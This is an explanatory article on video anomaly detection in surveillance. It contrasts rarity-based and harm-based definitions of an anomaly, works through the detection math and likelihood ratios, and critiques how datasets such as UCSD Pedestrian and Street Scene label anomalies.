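# Rare or Dangerous: Two Definitions of Anomalous Behaviour in Video Surveillance

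## What are the two definitions of an anomaly?

Video anomaly detection is a branch of computer vision in which software scores how anomalous each moment or region of a video is, and usually raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Its best-known use is surveillance. Streets, banks and shopping centres have far more cameras than people to watch them, and nearly all of the footage is uneventful, so a program that picks out the few minutes worth watching would save a lot of labour. Researchers also apply the method to road traffic and to patients at risk of falling. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) lists outlier detection, abnormal event detection and abnormal activity detection as other names for the same task.

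In video surveillance research, "anomaly" has two meanings. Some researchers use it for anything a camera rarely records, others for crimes, violence and accidents. Researchers often don't say which meaning they intend, and some state one but build a detector for the other.

### Four acts on one walkway

A fixed camera above a university walkway might record thousands of people on foot on a weekday. It might also record a student in a wheelchair, an assault, and a pickpocket who walks along with the crowd and steals a phone from someone's bag.

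| | Looks rare on this camera | Looks common on this camera |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | An assault | A pickpocket walking with the crowd |
| Harmless | A student in a wheelchair | Ordinary walking |

Under the rarity definition, an anomaly is behaviour that is improbable given what the camera normally records. This includes the left-hand column (the assault and the wheelchair). Under the threat definition, an anomaly is behaviour that causes or foreshadows harm, however often it occurs. This includes the top row (the assault and the pickpocket). The definitions classify assaults and ordinary walking the same way but differ on the wheelchair and the pickpocket, so anyone who tested a detector only on assaults and ordinary walking would never notice that there were two definitions.

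The wheelchair is a real case. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai, 2020) lists "wheelchair" among the anomaly types in the UCSD Pedestrian footage, which was then the most widely used test material in the field.

Theft may well be rare on this walkway, but the pickpocket's behaviour counts as common because the camera records one person walking close behind another at the usual speed, which happens all day. Other harmful events are themselves common. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019), a review of false alarms in computer security, gives the example of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests and can make up more than 30% of the observations.

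### From footage to alert

A detector first cuts the footage into short stretches or small regions. For each one, it computes features, which are numbers that summarise appearance and motion. It then compares the features with something it learned earlier, and designs differ at this step.

In one design, the software learns a model of normality, which is a statistical description of ordinary behaviour, from footage that engineers assume is normal. Zhu, Chen and Sultani (2020), in *Video Anomaly Detection for Smart Surveillance*, describe two popular ways to do this. Engineers can train a neural network to compress and rebuild normal frames, so that it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, or train it to predict the next frame. Either way, the size of the error is the anomaly score.

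The other design is a trained classifier, which learns from examples of both kinds. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, collected videos of thirteen kinds of event that matter to public safety, along with normal ones. Marking the exact moment of each crime would have taken too long, so they labelled whole videos only. Their network scores every segment, and training then compares the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one:

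$$\text{loss} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \max_i f(a_i) + \max_i f(n_i)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the score, the $a_i$ are segments of the anomalous video and the $n_i$ are segments of the normal one. If the top score is 0.9 in the anomalous video and 0.2 in the normal one, the loss is 0.3, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap. The loss uses the maximum because at least one segment of an anomalous video must contain the event, while no segment of a normal video does.

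Both designs end by comparing a score with a threshold. Ramachandra and colleagues stress that the score is a matter of degree. A tall man in a red shirt walking at one metre per second may match nobody in the training footage exactly, but he should score low, and a man moving at ten metres per second should score much higher. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but produces more false alarms.

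Changing the threshold cannot fix a mismatch between the two definitions. If the wheelchair gets a higher anomaly score than the pickpocket, every threshold that flags the pickpocket also flags the wheelchair. Engineers choose the definition earlier, when they supply the footage and labels.

### AUROC, and what it depends on

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of anomalous frames that the detector flags against the share of normal frames that it flags by mistake. The area under it has a simpler reading, which Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, write as

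$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the score of a random anomalous example and $s^-$ the score of a random normal one. It is the chance that the detector ranks the pair correctly, with half credit for a tie. Guessing earns 50%.

The AUROC depends on which examples count as anomalous. Suppose a rarity detector gives the wheelchair a score of 0.9, the assault 0.8, the pickpocket 0.2 and the ordinary walker 0.1. If the positives are the two rare acts, the wheelchair and the assault, all four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 100%. If the positives are the two harmful acts, the assault and the pickpocket, the wheelchair outranks both, so only two of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 50%, which is no better than chance.

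AUROC also averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. Song and Lee tested four vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a clip, on the videos that Sultani and colleagues collected. When Song and Lee turned the probabilities of the possible answers into scores, the average AUROC was about 85%. But at a threshold that flagged at most 1% of normal frames, the models caught only about 16% of anomalous ones. In a day of uneventful footage, 1% is more than fourteen minutes of false alarms.

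The results vary considerably by type of event. With yes-or-no questions, AUROC was 99% for assault and 83% for shoplifting, as expected if ordinary-looking harms are harder to spot. But it was 97% for stealing and only 73% for arson, even though a fire doesn't look ordinary, so conspicuousness can't be the whole explanation.

### The definitions that researchers write down

The most general definition, covering data of every kind, comes from *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020). Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". They then equate normality with a probability distribution and anomalies with its low-density regions, so their definition is based on rarity. The quoted wording could also cover common events. Ruff and colleagues mention that a user might specify the concept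 of normality, as a legal code does, and a theft would then deviate from it however often thefts happen. In most applications, though, nobody specifies the concept, and the software has to estimate it from data.

Ramachandra and colleagues adapt the idea to a single camera. They define anomalies as "unusual appearance or motion attributes", or usual ones in unusual places or at unusual times, so a bicycle is normal on a bike path and anomalous on a pavement. An anomaly doesn't have to be harmful. Their examples include a marching band as well as events a guard would want to know about, such as an unattended airport bag or a person falling.

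Other definitions build in importance to security. For Sharif and Djeraba (2012), in *An entropy approach for abnormal activities detection in video streams*, an abnormal event is an action or change of state that would be "very important for security management". Their detector measures something else. It tracks points in the image and computes how widely their directions of movement scatter:

$$C = 1 - \frac{R}{n}$$

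Here $n$ is the number of points, and $R$ is the distance from start to finish when $n$ unit arrows, one for each point's direction, are laid end to end. When everyone heads the same way, $R$ is close to $n$ and $C$ is close to zero. In a simulation with 50 points, $C$ was 0.01 when the directions lay within 30 degrees of one another and 0.90 when they ranged over the full circle. Sharif and Djeraba combine $C$ with the spread in the distances moved and call the result entropy. This is a sensible way to detect a crowd scattering in panic, but the pickpocket, who moves exactly as the crowd does, does not increase the entropy.

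*Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite mismatch. It describes the task as a search for events that "depart from expected behavior", which defines anomalies by rarity, but its detector looks for eight fixed public-safety hazards. Each hazard is paired with a harmless look-alike, such as a vehicle losing control with controlled braking or parking. The system scores how well a clip matches written descriptions of the hazard, then subtracts the better of its matches with the look-alike and with ordinary activity. The resulting score does not take into account how often the camera has recorded such an event. A positive score is a provisional sign of danger, which a vision-language model then checks against the frames before and after.

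Zhu and colleagues are unusually direct about the conflict. They point out that riding a bicycle across a campus is novel to a model that has only seen people walking, but should not in general count as an anomaly "for security purpose". They would call flagging everything new "novelty detection" and keep it separate from surveillance. Yet their own entry opens by defining anomalies as events that are "unusual and signify irregular behavior", which does not clearly require a threat.

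### Anomaly, outlier and novelty

More precise terms might have kept the meanings separate. Ruff and colleagues explain them with an example in which the normal data are pictures of cats. A dog is an anomaly because a different process produced it. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier, an improbable case of the normal process. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, a sign that the normal process has changed and that the model needs an update.

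The student in the wheelchair on the walkway is an outlier, going to class like many others but travelling in a less common way. The assault comes closer to an anomaly in the strict sense. If the university starts using delivery robots, the first one would be a novelty. A security office would treat these three cases very differently.

Ruff and colleagues draw this distinction but then call all three anomalies for a practical reason: all three lie in regions of low probability, and the methods for finding them are essentially the same. That is a fair description of the methods, but it also means that an operator cannot tell from a low probability alone which of the three has appeared.

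Restoring the distinction would only partly help. A different process need not be harmful, as the marching band shows. The pickpocket fits none of the three terms, because the process is different but the visible behaviour is highly probable. An older definition by the statistician Hawkins, which Zohrevand and Glässer quote, has the same limit. Hawkins defines an outlier as something that deviates so much that one suspects "it was generated by a different mechanism". A careful thief does not visibly deviate, so an observer would have no reason to suspect a different mechanism. In computer security, attackers try to blend in with normal traffic, so Zohrevand and Glässer conclude that high accuracy at finding anomalies does not guarantee reliable detection of malicious acts.

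### Why the word "normal" carries both meanings

The confusion may come from everyday language. *Normality*, by Bear and Knobe, reports a series of experiments on how people judge what is normal. In the simplest, 92 online participants considered 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance.

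A correlation like this does not show the cause, so Bear and Knobe also invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar". They showed 302 people a hundred stagnars of different lengths, for one second each, with a letter grade for how well each one worked for hunting. They varied both the typical length and the length that earned the best grade. When people then had to produce a "normal" stagnar, their answers shifted towards both the typical length and the best one. The answers of people who had to produce an "average" stagnar did not shift towards the best length, so the first group had not simply misremembered what was typical.

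However, what people consider normal is not a fixed blend of the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, but 6 of the 20 normal values still fell outside the range between them. Three of those six did so again in a larger repeat. Results for wrongdoing were mixed. Participants put the normal share of students who cheat on an exam at 16%, far below the 35% they gave as the average, but they put the normal amount of tax cheating slightly above the average. Wysocki (2024), in *Normality*, likewise found that judgements of normality shift with both frequency and goodness, though two of the four experiments do not settle how some individuals judge.

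None of these participants was watching surveillance footage, so it is an inference that the people who label it mix the two senses in the same way. The inference is plausible because Sultani and colleagues remark that anomalous behaviour is "quite subjective and can vary largely from person to person", and an annotator told only to mark what is abnormal has no reason to separate strange behaviour from wrong behaviour.

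Prompts for vision-language models now explicitly mix the two definitions. The prompt in *TAU-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand anomalies in video, groups abnormal events, dangerous states, accidents and violations of the scene's context under the single answer "Abnormal". Song and Lee's yes-or-no prompt asks whether a clip is "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous". Depending on how that question is read, "yes" would be a correct answer for the wheelchair or for the pickpocket.

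## What does a rarity detector assume about harmful events?

A detector trained only on ordinary footage has no information about assaults or thefts. It can still rank everything the camera records by familiarity, and using that ranking for security assumes that harmful events will be concentrated at the unfamiliar end. How far this is true is an empirical question. But the condition harmful events must meet for the ranking to be good can be worked out beforehand, and it is demanding.

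### The low-density set

Ruff and colleagues write the rarity definition as a formula. Let $x$ stand for the features of an event, and let $p(x)$ be the density of ordinary behaviour, which measures how concentrated ordinary behaviour is around $x$. The anomalies are the points where this density is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p(x) \le \tau\}$$

When the features are categories, such as walking or running, $p$ is the probability of each category. When they are measurements, such as speed, $p$ is a probability per unit of measurement.

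Engineers can set $\tau$ by deciding how many false alarms they will tolerate. If they accept alerts on 5% of ordinary events, they look for the smallest region of feature values that contains the other 95%, and everything outside it counts as an anomaly. For a bell curve, that region is everything within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. This works only if ordinary behaviour is concentrated enough for a small region to hold most of it, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. The assumption does not restrict where anomalies can lie.

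*Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) still uses this definition. Its method scores each event by its surprisal, $-\log p(x)$, and uses that score to estimate how often an ordinary event would have a density at least as low. An anomaly in this sense need not be extreme. On a path shared by walkers and cyclists, a speed halfway between the two groups' typical speeds could have a lower density than either.

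Many video detectors never calculate $p$. Those that compress and rebuild frames use the rebuilding error instead, which has its own bias. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026), which reviews similar detectors in particle physics, reports that complex inputs tend to get large errors whether or not the training data contained them. A network trained on simple particle jets flags more complex ones, but a network trained on the complex jets struggles to flag the simple ones. A crowded frame could likewise score higher than an empty one because it is more complex, however often the camera records crowds.

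### The best possible ranking

Suppose someone did know the threat distribution, and let $q(x)$ be its density. The likelihood ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for any given rate of false alarms, flagging the events with the highest ratio $q/p$ catches the largest possible share of harmful ones. Flagging a type of behaviour adds false alarms in proportion to $p$ and catches harmful events in proportion to $q$, so the types with the highest ratio catch the most harmful events per false alarm. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) point out in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking events by this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

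A rarity detector ranks events by $1/p$, which accounts for the false alarms that flagging an event would raise but not for the harmful behaviour it would catch. This ranking matches the ranking by $q/p$ if $q$ is uniform, meaning that harmful behaviour is equally likely to take every observable form, because $q/p$ is then a constant divided by $p$.

Uniformity is the simplest case in which this works. Järve and colleagues derive the general condition that $r$ must be a decreasing function of $p$. For example, $q$ could be proportional to the square root of $p$, in which case harmful people would also prefer common behaviour, but less strongly than everyone else does. The condition is still strict, because two acts that are equally common among ordinary people must also be equally common among harmful ones. If jogging and pushing a pram are equally common among ordinary people on a walkway,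 they must be equally common among attackers too.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe tracks on a walkway, where a track is one person's path through the picture.

| Behaviour | Share of ordinary tracks ($p$) | Share of harmful tracks ($q$) | Ratio $q/p$ | Rank by rarity | Rank by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 4 | 4 |
| Long standing | 0.045 | 0.30 | 6.7 | 3 | 2 |
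| Running | 0.0049 | 0.0999 | 20.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Skateboarding | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |

A detector that ranks behaviours by rarity puts skateboarding first, even though skateboarding is equally common among ordinary and harmful people (one in 10,000) and so gives no information about harm. Running is about twenty times as common among harmful tracks as among ordinary ones, so it comes first when behaviours are ranked by the ratio of those two frequencies.

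Suppose the camera records a million ordinary tracks and 100 harmful ones. If the system flags every track with $p$ at or below 0.005, including the runners and the skateboarders, it flags about 5,000 ordinary tracks and about 10 harmful ones, so about one alert in 500 is for a harmful track.

This yield is poor mostly because there are so few harmful tracks, and ranking by likelihood ratio would not fix it. A guard who knew the ratios and flagged only runners would still get 4,900 harmless alerts for the same ten catches. The choice of ranking matters more when the guard has time for only 100 false alarms. Under the rarity rule, all 100 are skateboarders, and the guard catches 0.01 harmful tracks on average. Flagging 2% of runners at random would instead catch 0.2 on average, twenty times as many. Yet the AUROC is 67.65% for both rankings, because skateboarders make up such a small share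 of both the harmful and the harmless tracks.

Sixty of the 100 harmful people walk, and both rules rank them last. Walking is slight evidence of innocence with these numbers. A better formula could not find those sixty people from the same four categories, so the system would need other features.

Ranking by rarity would be right if harmful people were equally likely to walk, stand, run or skateboard, but then a quarter of all harmful people on the walkway would be on skateboards. With $q$ at 0.25 for each activity, the ratios would be 0.26, 5.6, 51 and 2,500 respectively, increasing with rarity.

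### The assumption of uniform harm

The assumption that anomalies are uniformly distributed is standard, though few people would defend it as a description of crime. Ruff and colleagues find it implicit in two well-known methods: kernel density estimation, which builds up $p$ by placing a small bump at every training observation, and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. They regard uniformity as a default for people who have no information about anomalies, and add that a more informed assumption can improve detection if it is accurate.

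*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) traces the point to work by Steinwart and colleagues in 2005. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) restricts its theory to uniform anomalies "for simplicity". More recently, *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) describes the uniform distribution as a frequent approximation, and *BAAF* (2026) calls the assumption common in work on both images and video.

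The assumption is easier to accept in a factory. *BAAF* gives the example of a screw, which could be scratched in a huge number of places, often with no place more likely than another. A thief has reasons to walk, to wait near a cash machine and to avoid attention. Harmful behaviour should therefore cluster, often around things that ordinary people also do. Clustering can cause a second problem if nobody has removed the anomalies from the training footage. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that anomalies that recur in training data can form a dense region of their own, which a density-based detector may then miss.

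*Behavior Subtraction* (Jodoin, Saligrama and Konrad, 2009) states the assumption explicitly for surveillance. The density of anomalies is unknown, so researchers usually assume it is uniform, which makes a threshold on $p$ the most powerful test. In the paper's experiments, the software measures the size of the moving objects that pass each pixel over a short period. One version stores the highest value from a training video and raises an alert when new footage exceeds it by a set margin.

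At a busy junction, the software ignored the cars and flagged a tram. In another test, after training on video of a single pedestrian and fluttering leaves, it flagged a large group of people walking past. It also flagged abandoned objects and people lingering, which a guard may well want to know about. But it flagged both the tram and the abandoned objects because they exceeded the training values.

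An engineer could instead base $q$ on known cases of harm, but this can cause the opposite error. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, illustrate it with blood pressure. Suppose every sick patient in the training data has high blood pressure. A new patient with very low pressure will then pass as normal, because low pressure is even rarer among the known sick patients than among the healthy ones. Lau and colleagues propose a mixture:

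$$q_{\text{mix}}(x) = s\,q_{\text{known}}(x) + (1-s)\,u(x)$$

Here $u$ is uniform and $s$ is the weight on known cases. In practice, they add artificial anomalies drawn at random from the whole range of feature values. They report that this improved detection on five datasets, sometimes for kinds of anomaly absent from training as well as known ones.

The uniform part allows for unforeseen harm, but even a small weight on it can put the rarest harmless behaviour back at the top of the list. On the invented walkway, a weight of 1% raises the ratio for skateboarding from 1 to 26, ahead of running at 21.

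No choice of $q$ covers every possibility. Amram and colleagues cite a proof that no statistical test can have power against all alternatives, and *A Radon-Nikodým Perspective on Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that anomaly detection is impossible without some restriction on the possible distributions. A detector therefore relies on an assumption about harm even if its engineers did not choose one. Choosing well is also hard because labelled footage of real harm is scarce.

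### Density depends on the scale of measurement

A rarity detector might at least seem to give a firm answer about which events are rare. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that for measured quantities it does not, even if the software knows $p$ exactly. Suppose engineers re-express each observation $x$ as $y = f(x)$, where $f$ is reversible, so that no information is lost. The density of the same event becomes

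$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

where $f'(x)$ is the rate at which $f$ stretches the scale around $x$. (With several features, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant takes its place.) Density falls where $f$ spreads observations apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

If the time people spend waiting at some spot follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, so that $p(t) = e^{-t}$, then a five-minute wait has a far lower density than a one-second pause. Engineers often take logarithms of quantities that vary widely, which here multiplies the density by $t$ and gives the one-second pause the lower density.

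A third scale removes the difference. Let $u = 1 - e^{-t}$, the cumulative distribution of the waiting times, which gives the share of waits shorter than $t$. Its rate of change is $e^{-t}$, the same as the density over $t$, so the density over $u$ is $e^{-t}/e^{-t} = 1$ for every wait.

| Scale | Density of a one-second wait | Density of a five-minute wait | Rarer event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.98 | 0.0067 | Five minutes |
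| Logarithm of minutes | 0.016 | 0.034 | One second |
| Share of shorter waits | 1 | 1 | Neither |

All three rows describe the same people waiting for the same lengths of time.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a re-expression that alters only one feature can produce any ranking of the points. With two or more features, a re-expression can even swap the densities of a typical point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Training a network to produce features that follow a bell curve therefore does not solve the problem, because many different arrangements of the same events follow the same curve.

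The likelihood ratio doesn't have this weakness. Re-expression divides $q$ and $p$ by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{q_Y(y)}{p_Y(y)} = \frac{q_X(x)/|f'(x)|}{p_X(x)/|f'(x)|} = \frac{q_X(x)}{p_X(x)}$$

A uniform distribution, however, may not stay uniform when the scale changes. If harmful waits are uniformly distributed in minutes, they are not uniformly distributed in the logarithm of minutes. So when engineers change the scale on which they record behaviour, they also change a rarity detector's implicit assumption about harm, probably without anyone noticing.

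Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely re-express footage to fool a detector, but point out that cameras and image processing already transform it in ways that engineers may not fully understand.

Evidence from physics suggests that even a routine choice of scale can change which events count as rare. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, ranked simulated particle collisions by estimated density, once using a pair of masses and once using the logarithms of those masses. When they took the 1% most anomalous collisions from each ranking, the two selections overlapped on only about 20% of events. Some of the difference may come from errors in the estimates, since the true densities were unknown. But a method based on likelihood ratios performed the same on both scales.

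Some changes of scale, such as converting metres to feet, don't affect the ranking because they stretch every part of the scale equally. Replacing a fixed threshold with a quota, such as the rarest 1% of events, does not by itself solve the problem, because Kasieczka and colleagues used a quota and still got two very different selections.

### Merging and splitting categories

Engineers could avoid densities by sorting behaviour into categories, each with an ordinary probability. Le Lan and Dinh note that the result then depends on the choice of categories.

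On the invented walkway, long standing has a probability of 0.045, well above the threshold of 0.005. Suppose the software starts recording which of ten stretches of the walkway a person is standing in, and people spread evenly among them. Long standing then splits into ten categories, each with a probability of 0.0045, which is below the threshold. People behave as they did before, but for every million ordinary tracks, the system now raises 45,000 more harmless alerts. It also catches 30 more of the 100 harmful tracks.

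Merging categories has the reverse effect. If the software counts skateboarders and walkers together as "moving along the path", the combined category has a probability of 0.9501, and the system no longer flags skateboarders.

Splitting a category does not by itself raise a likelihood ratio, but it always raises a rarity score, even when the new detail has nothing to do with harm. If harmful and ordinary people both spread evenly over the ten stretches, the likelihood ratio is still 6.7 in each. If the harmful people gather beside a cash machine, the ratio rises there and falls elsewhere. Merging categories can hide this useful information.

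### Can well-chosen features supply the missing knowledge?

Defenders of density methods can accept this criticism and reply that engineers choose features in which they expect the events of interest to look unusual. Their choice of features adds prior knowledge that the formula lacks.

For a single measurement, re-expressing the data through the cumulative distribution of harmful behaviour makes $q$ uniform, and on that scale rarity gives the best possible ranking. Järve and colleagues suspect that a suitable transformation always exists, but they leave the question to later work. But finding this scale requires knowing $q$, and a rarity detector is meant to work without that knowledge.

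In practice, engineers rely on judgement. Reiss and Hoshen (2022), in *Attribute-based Representations for Accurate and Interpretable Video Anomaly Detection*, start from a "working hypothesis" that unusual velocity helps to identify anomalies. Their software finds each person or object, measures how fast it moves in each direction and, for people, records their pose as the positions of points on the body. It then scores how unusual the velocity and pose are compared with normal footage. These two features leave out clothing and colour, so an unusual coat would not affect their scores.

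Reiss and Hoshen also added general-purpose image features, because velocity and pose missed some anomalies. The combined system reached an AUROC of 85.9% on ShanghaiTech, a set of campus footage, the best result in their comparison at the time. The anomalies in that footage include robberies and fights, but also people riding bicycles in pedestrian areas. The score therefore shows that the features work well for the events the dataset labels anomalous, but does not show how well they detect harmful events in particular.

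Choosing a feature also leaves its scale undecided. For ShanghaiTech, Reiss and Hoshen divide each object's motion by the height of its bounding box, which makes near and distant people more comparable. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from their hypothesis about velocity, and neither does the choice between speed and its logarithm. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem remains even when the features contain only relevant information.

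Recent experiments confirm that the form of the data makes a large difference. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) discusses a well-known failure in which researchers trained a density model on the pixels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 6.4%, far worse than guessing, because the model nearly always gave the unfamiliar pictures the higher density.

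Kim and colleagues tried the same kind of score on 47 tabular datasets, where it had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods they compared, about 86%. They attribute the contrast to tables usually having fewer columns than images have pixels, and to the columns being less strongly correlated. Another possible reason, which would support the defenders' reply, is that people often choose a table's columns because they expect them to matter, whereas nobody chooses individual pixels.

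Learned features do not reliably do the same job. When Kim and colleagues applied their score to features that neural networks had extracted from images and text, the AUROC was 95% on CIFAR-10, 58% on the house numbers and 50% on a set of film reviews. Järve and colleagues also modelled density on features from an image classifier. On the harder comparisons with CIFAR-10, their AUROC was 87%, against 91% for the best rival method. On ImageNet-200, which has 200 kinds of image, it was only 52%, against 84%. They suspect that their density model was too small for so many classes, so the features may not have caused the poor result. Their anomalies were pictures from other datasets, so the tests measured how well the method detects unfamiliar images, not danger.

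### Estimating the ratio without labelling events

Physicists have a method that approximates the likelihood ratio without anyone labelling individual events. As Amram and colleagues explain, it needs two samples, one of which contains a larger share of the events of interest. Call the shares $f_1$ and $f_2$. A classifier trained only to tell the two samples apart will, with enough data, learn to rank events by

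$$\frac{f_1\,r(x) + (1 - f_1)}{f_2\,r(x) + (1 - f_2)}$$

This quantity rises with $r$ whenever $f_1 > f_2$, so it ranks events exactly as the likelihood ratio does. Ranking events this way doesn't require knowing the two shares or identifying a single event of interest.

In surveillance, the two samples might be footage from hours with and without a reported theft. The method assumes that ordinary behaviour is the same in both. If thefts happen mostly on busy evenings, the classifier will learn to recognise busy evenings. The method also needs enough events of interest, because with very few, the classifier tends to fit chance differences between the samples. On the invented walkway, only one track in 10,000 is harmful, so the classifier could easily fit chance differences instead of the harmful behaviour.

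## What have dataset makers labelled as anomalous?

Most researchers who build anomaly detectors use footage in which someone else has already marked the anomalous moments, and they report how well their detector's scores agree with those labels. The people who labelled a few popular datasets have therefore strongly influenced what counts as an anomaly.

### Anything but walking along the path

UCSD Pedestrian, released in 2010, contains footage from two fixed cameras above campus walkways. According to Ramachandra and colleagues, the dataset counts every non-pedestrian object as anomalous, along with any unusual movement by a pedestrian. The labels are "biker", "skater", "cart", "wheelchair", "other" and "walk across", which applies to pedestrians who cross the walkway instead of following it.

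None of these labels describes a harm. *Street Scene* (Ramachandra and Jones, 2019) counts only five types of anomaly in the same footage, with no separate type for wheelchairs, which presumably fall under "other". It also points out that software can find every anomaly in UCSD by processing one frame at a time. A detector can do well by recognising wheels, without analysing what anyone does. Zhu and colleagues report that the best AUROC on footage from the second camera had reached 97.8% by 2020.

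Other single-camera datasets mix trivial events with slightly suspicious ones. In the Subway footage, the anomalies include people jumping a turnstile and a janitor cleaning the walls. In CUHK Avenue, where most of the events are staged, they include a child skipping and a person throwing papers into the air.

### A Day on Campus

Mantini, Li and Shah (2020), in *A Day on Campus*, apply the rarity definition more openly than anyone else. They recorded one university walkway for 24 hours and tried to capture how often people naturally did each thing there. They consider an event more anomalous the less probable it is. They distinguish this from the use of "anomalous" for criminal or malicious activity, and prefer to call their own events "low-frequency". They concede that a very improbable event need not matter much for surveillance.

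Their list has 25 types and 721 events:

| Event | Count | Event | Count | Event | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding a bike | 196 | Person vending | 16 | Holding a sign | 3 |
| Walking on grass | 141 | Standing on walkway | 14 | Walking with balloons | 2 |
| Driving a golf cart | 102 | Bending | 14 | Bag left behind | 2 |
| Walking with a suitcase | 41 | Walking a dog | 10 | Truck on walkway | 1 |
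| Having a conversation | 38 | Riding a mobility scooter | 9 | Person on knee scooter | 1 |
| Riding a skateboard | 34 | Running | 8 | Camera overexposure | 1 |
| Birds flying | 27 | Group of people | 7 | Person smoking | 1 |
| Walking with a bike | 24 | Cat or dog | 5 | | |
| Pushing a cart | 21 | Crowd gathering | 3 | | |

Only the bag left behind, which occurs twice, would clearly interest a security guard. A perfect detector for this dataset would raise 721 alerts in a day, nearly all for people going to class or work.

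Even these frequencies depend on judgement. Annotators marked the 721 events by hand. Software then detected the people in each frame and counted as walking everyone the annotators had not marked, an estimated 31,675 people. "Walking" therefore covers anything the annotators did not think worth marking. They marked only 38 conversations among nearly 32,000 passers-by, which seems too few, so they probably marked mainly people who had stopped to talk. Walking with a suitcase counts as rare because it has its own category, unlike walking with a backpack, which counts as normal.

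The counts have also changed. The dataset's project page, *ADOC*, lists 875 events, including 58 conversations and 238 cyclists. It lists 132 people on the grass, compared with 141 in the paper, so the differences can't be due only to added events. The page also shows a person with an umbrella, which is not among the paper's 25 types, though umbrellas would presumably be common on a rainy day.

Mantini and colleagues also account for rarity when grading detectors. A detector that never raised an alert would be right about 98% of all events, walkers included, so they give rare types more weight than their frequency alone would. In the simplest weighting they consider, every type counts equally, so detecting the one person on a knee scooter counts as much as detecting all 196 cyclists. They move away from this weighting because it could favour detectors that raise too many false alarms about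 walkers.

### Street Scene

Ramachandra and Jones filmed a two-lane city street with bike lanes and pavements. They define an anomalous event as a segment of video "significantly different from anything occurring in the training video", and add that what this means depends on the application. They labelled 205 events of 17 types in the test footage:

| Event | Count | Event | Count | Event | Count |
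|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaywalking | 61 | Cyclist on pavement | 7 | Skateboarder in bike lane | 2 |
| Cyclist outside lane | 42 | Pedestrian reverses direction | 6 | Person sitting on bench | 2 |
| Loitering | 36 | Car makes a U-turn | 5 | Parking officer ticketing a car | 1 |
| Dog on pavement | 11 | Car illegally parked | 5 | Car turning from parking space | 1 |
| Car outside lane | 10 | Person opening car boot | 4 | Motorcycle drives onto pavement | 1 |
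| Worker in bushes | 8 | Person leaves car on street side | 3 | | |

In 123 of the 205 events (60%), a person or vehicle is in a part of the street meant for something else. These events fit neither definition well. Jaywalking, for example, breaks a rule but usually harms nobody, and it is not obviously rare. The test footage lasts about 2.7 hours (146,410 frames at 15 frames per second), and a jaywalker appears on average every two minutes and 40 seconds. The true rate on that street may be lower if Ramachandra and Jones chose test videos because they contained anomalies.

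The list also includes people whose job is to look after the street, namely the parking officer and the worker in the bushes. Both the illegally parked car and the officer who might ticket it are labelled as anomalies.

### The judgement inside "normal" footage

The training footage for Street Scene lasts about 63 minutes and contains no jaywalkers. It would be expected to contain about 24 at the rate in the test footage, but Ramachandra and Jones selected only videos that met a written set of conditions. Pedestrians had to be walking, jogging or pushing a pram in one direction on a pavement, getting into or out of a car, or standing at a parking meter. Cars had to be "legally parked", driving in the appropriate direction or making a legal turn, among other permitted actions. Cyclists had to be riding the right way in a bike lane or turning into or out of one.

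UCSD shows the same pattern. Ramachandra and Jones count 54 anomalous events in the 36 test clips from the first camera, an average of 1.5 per clip. The 34 training clips from that camera contain none.

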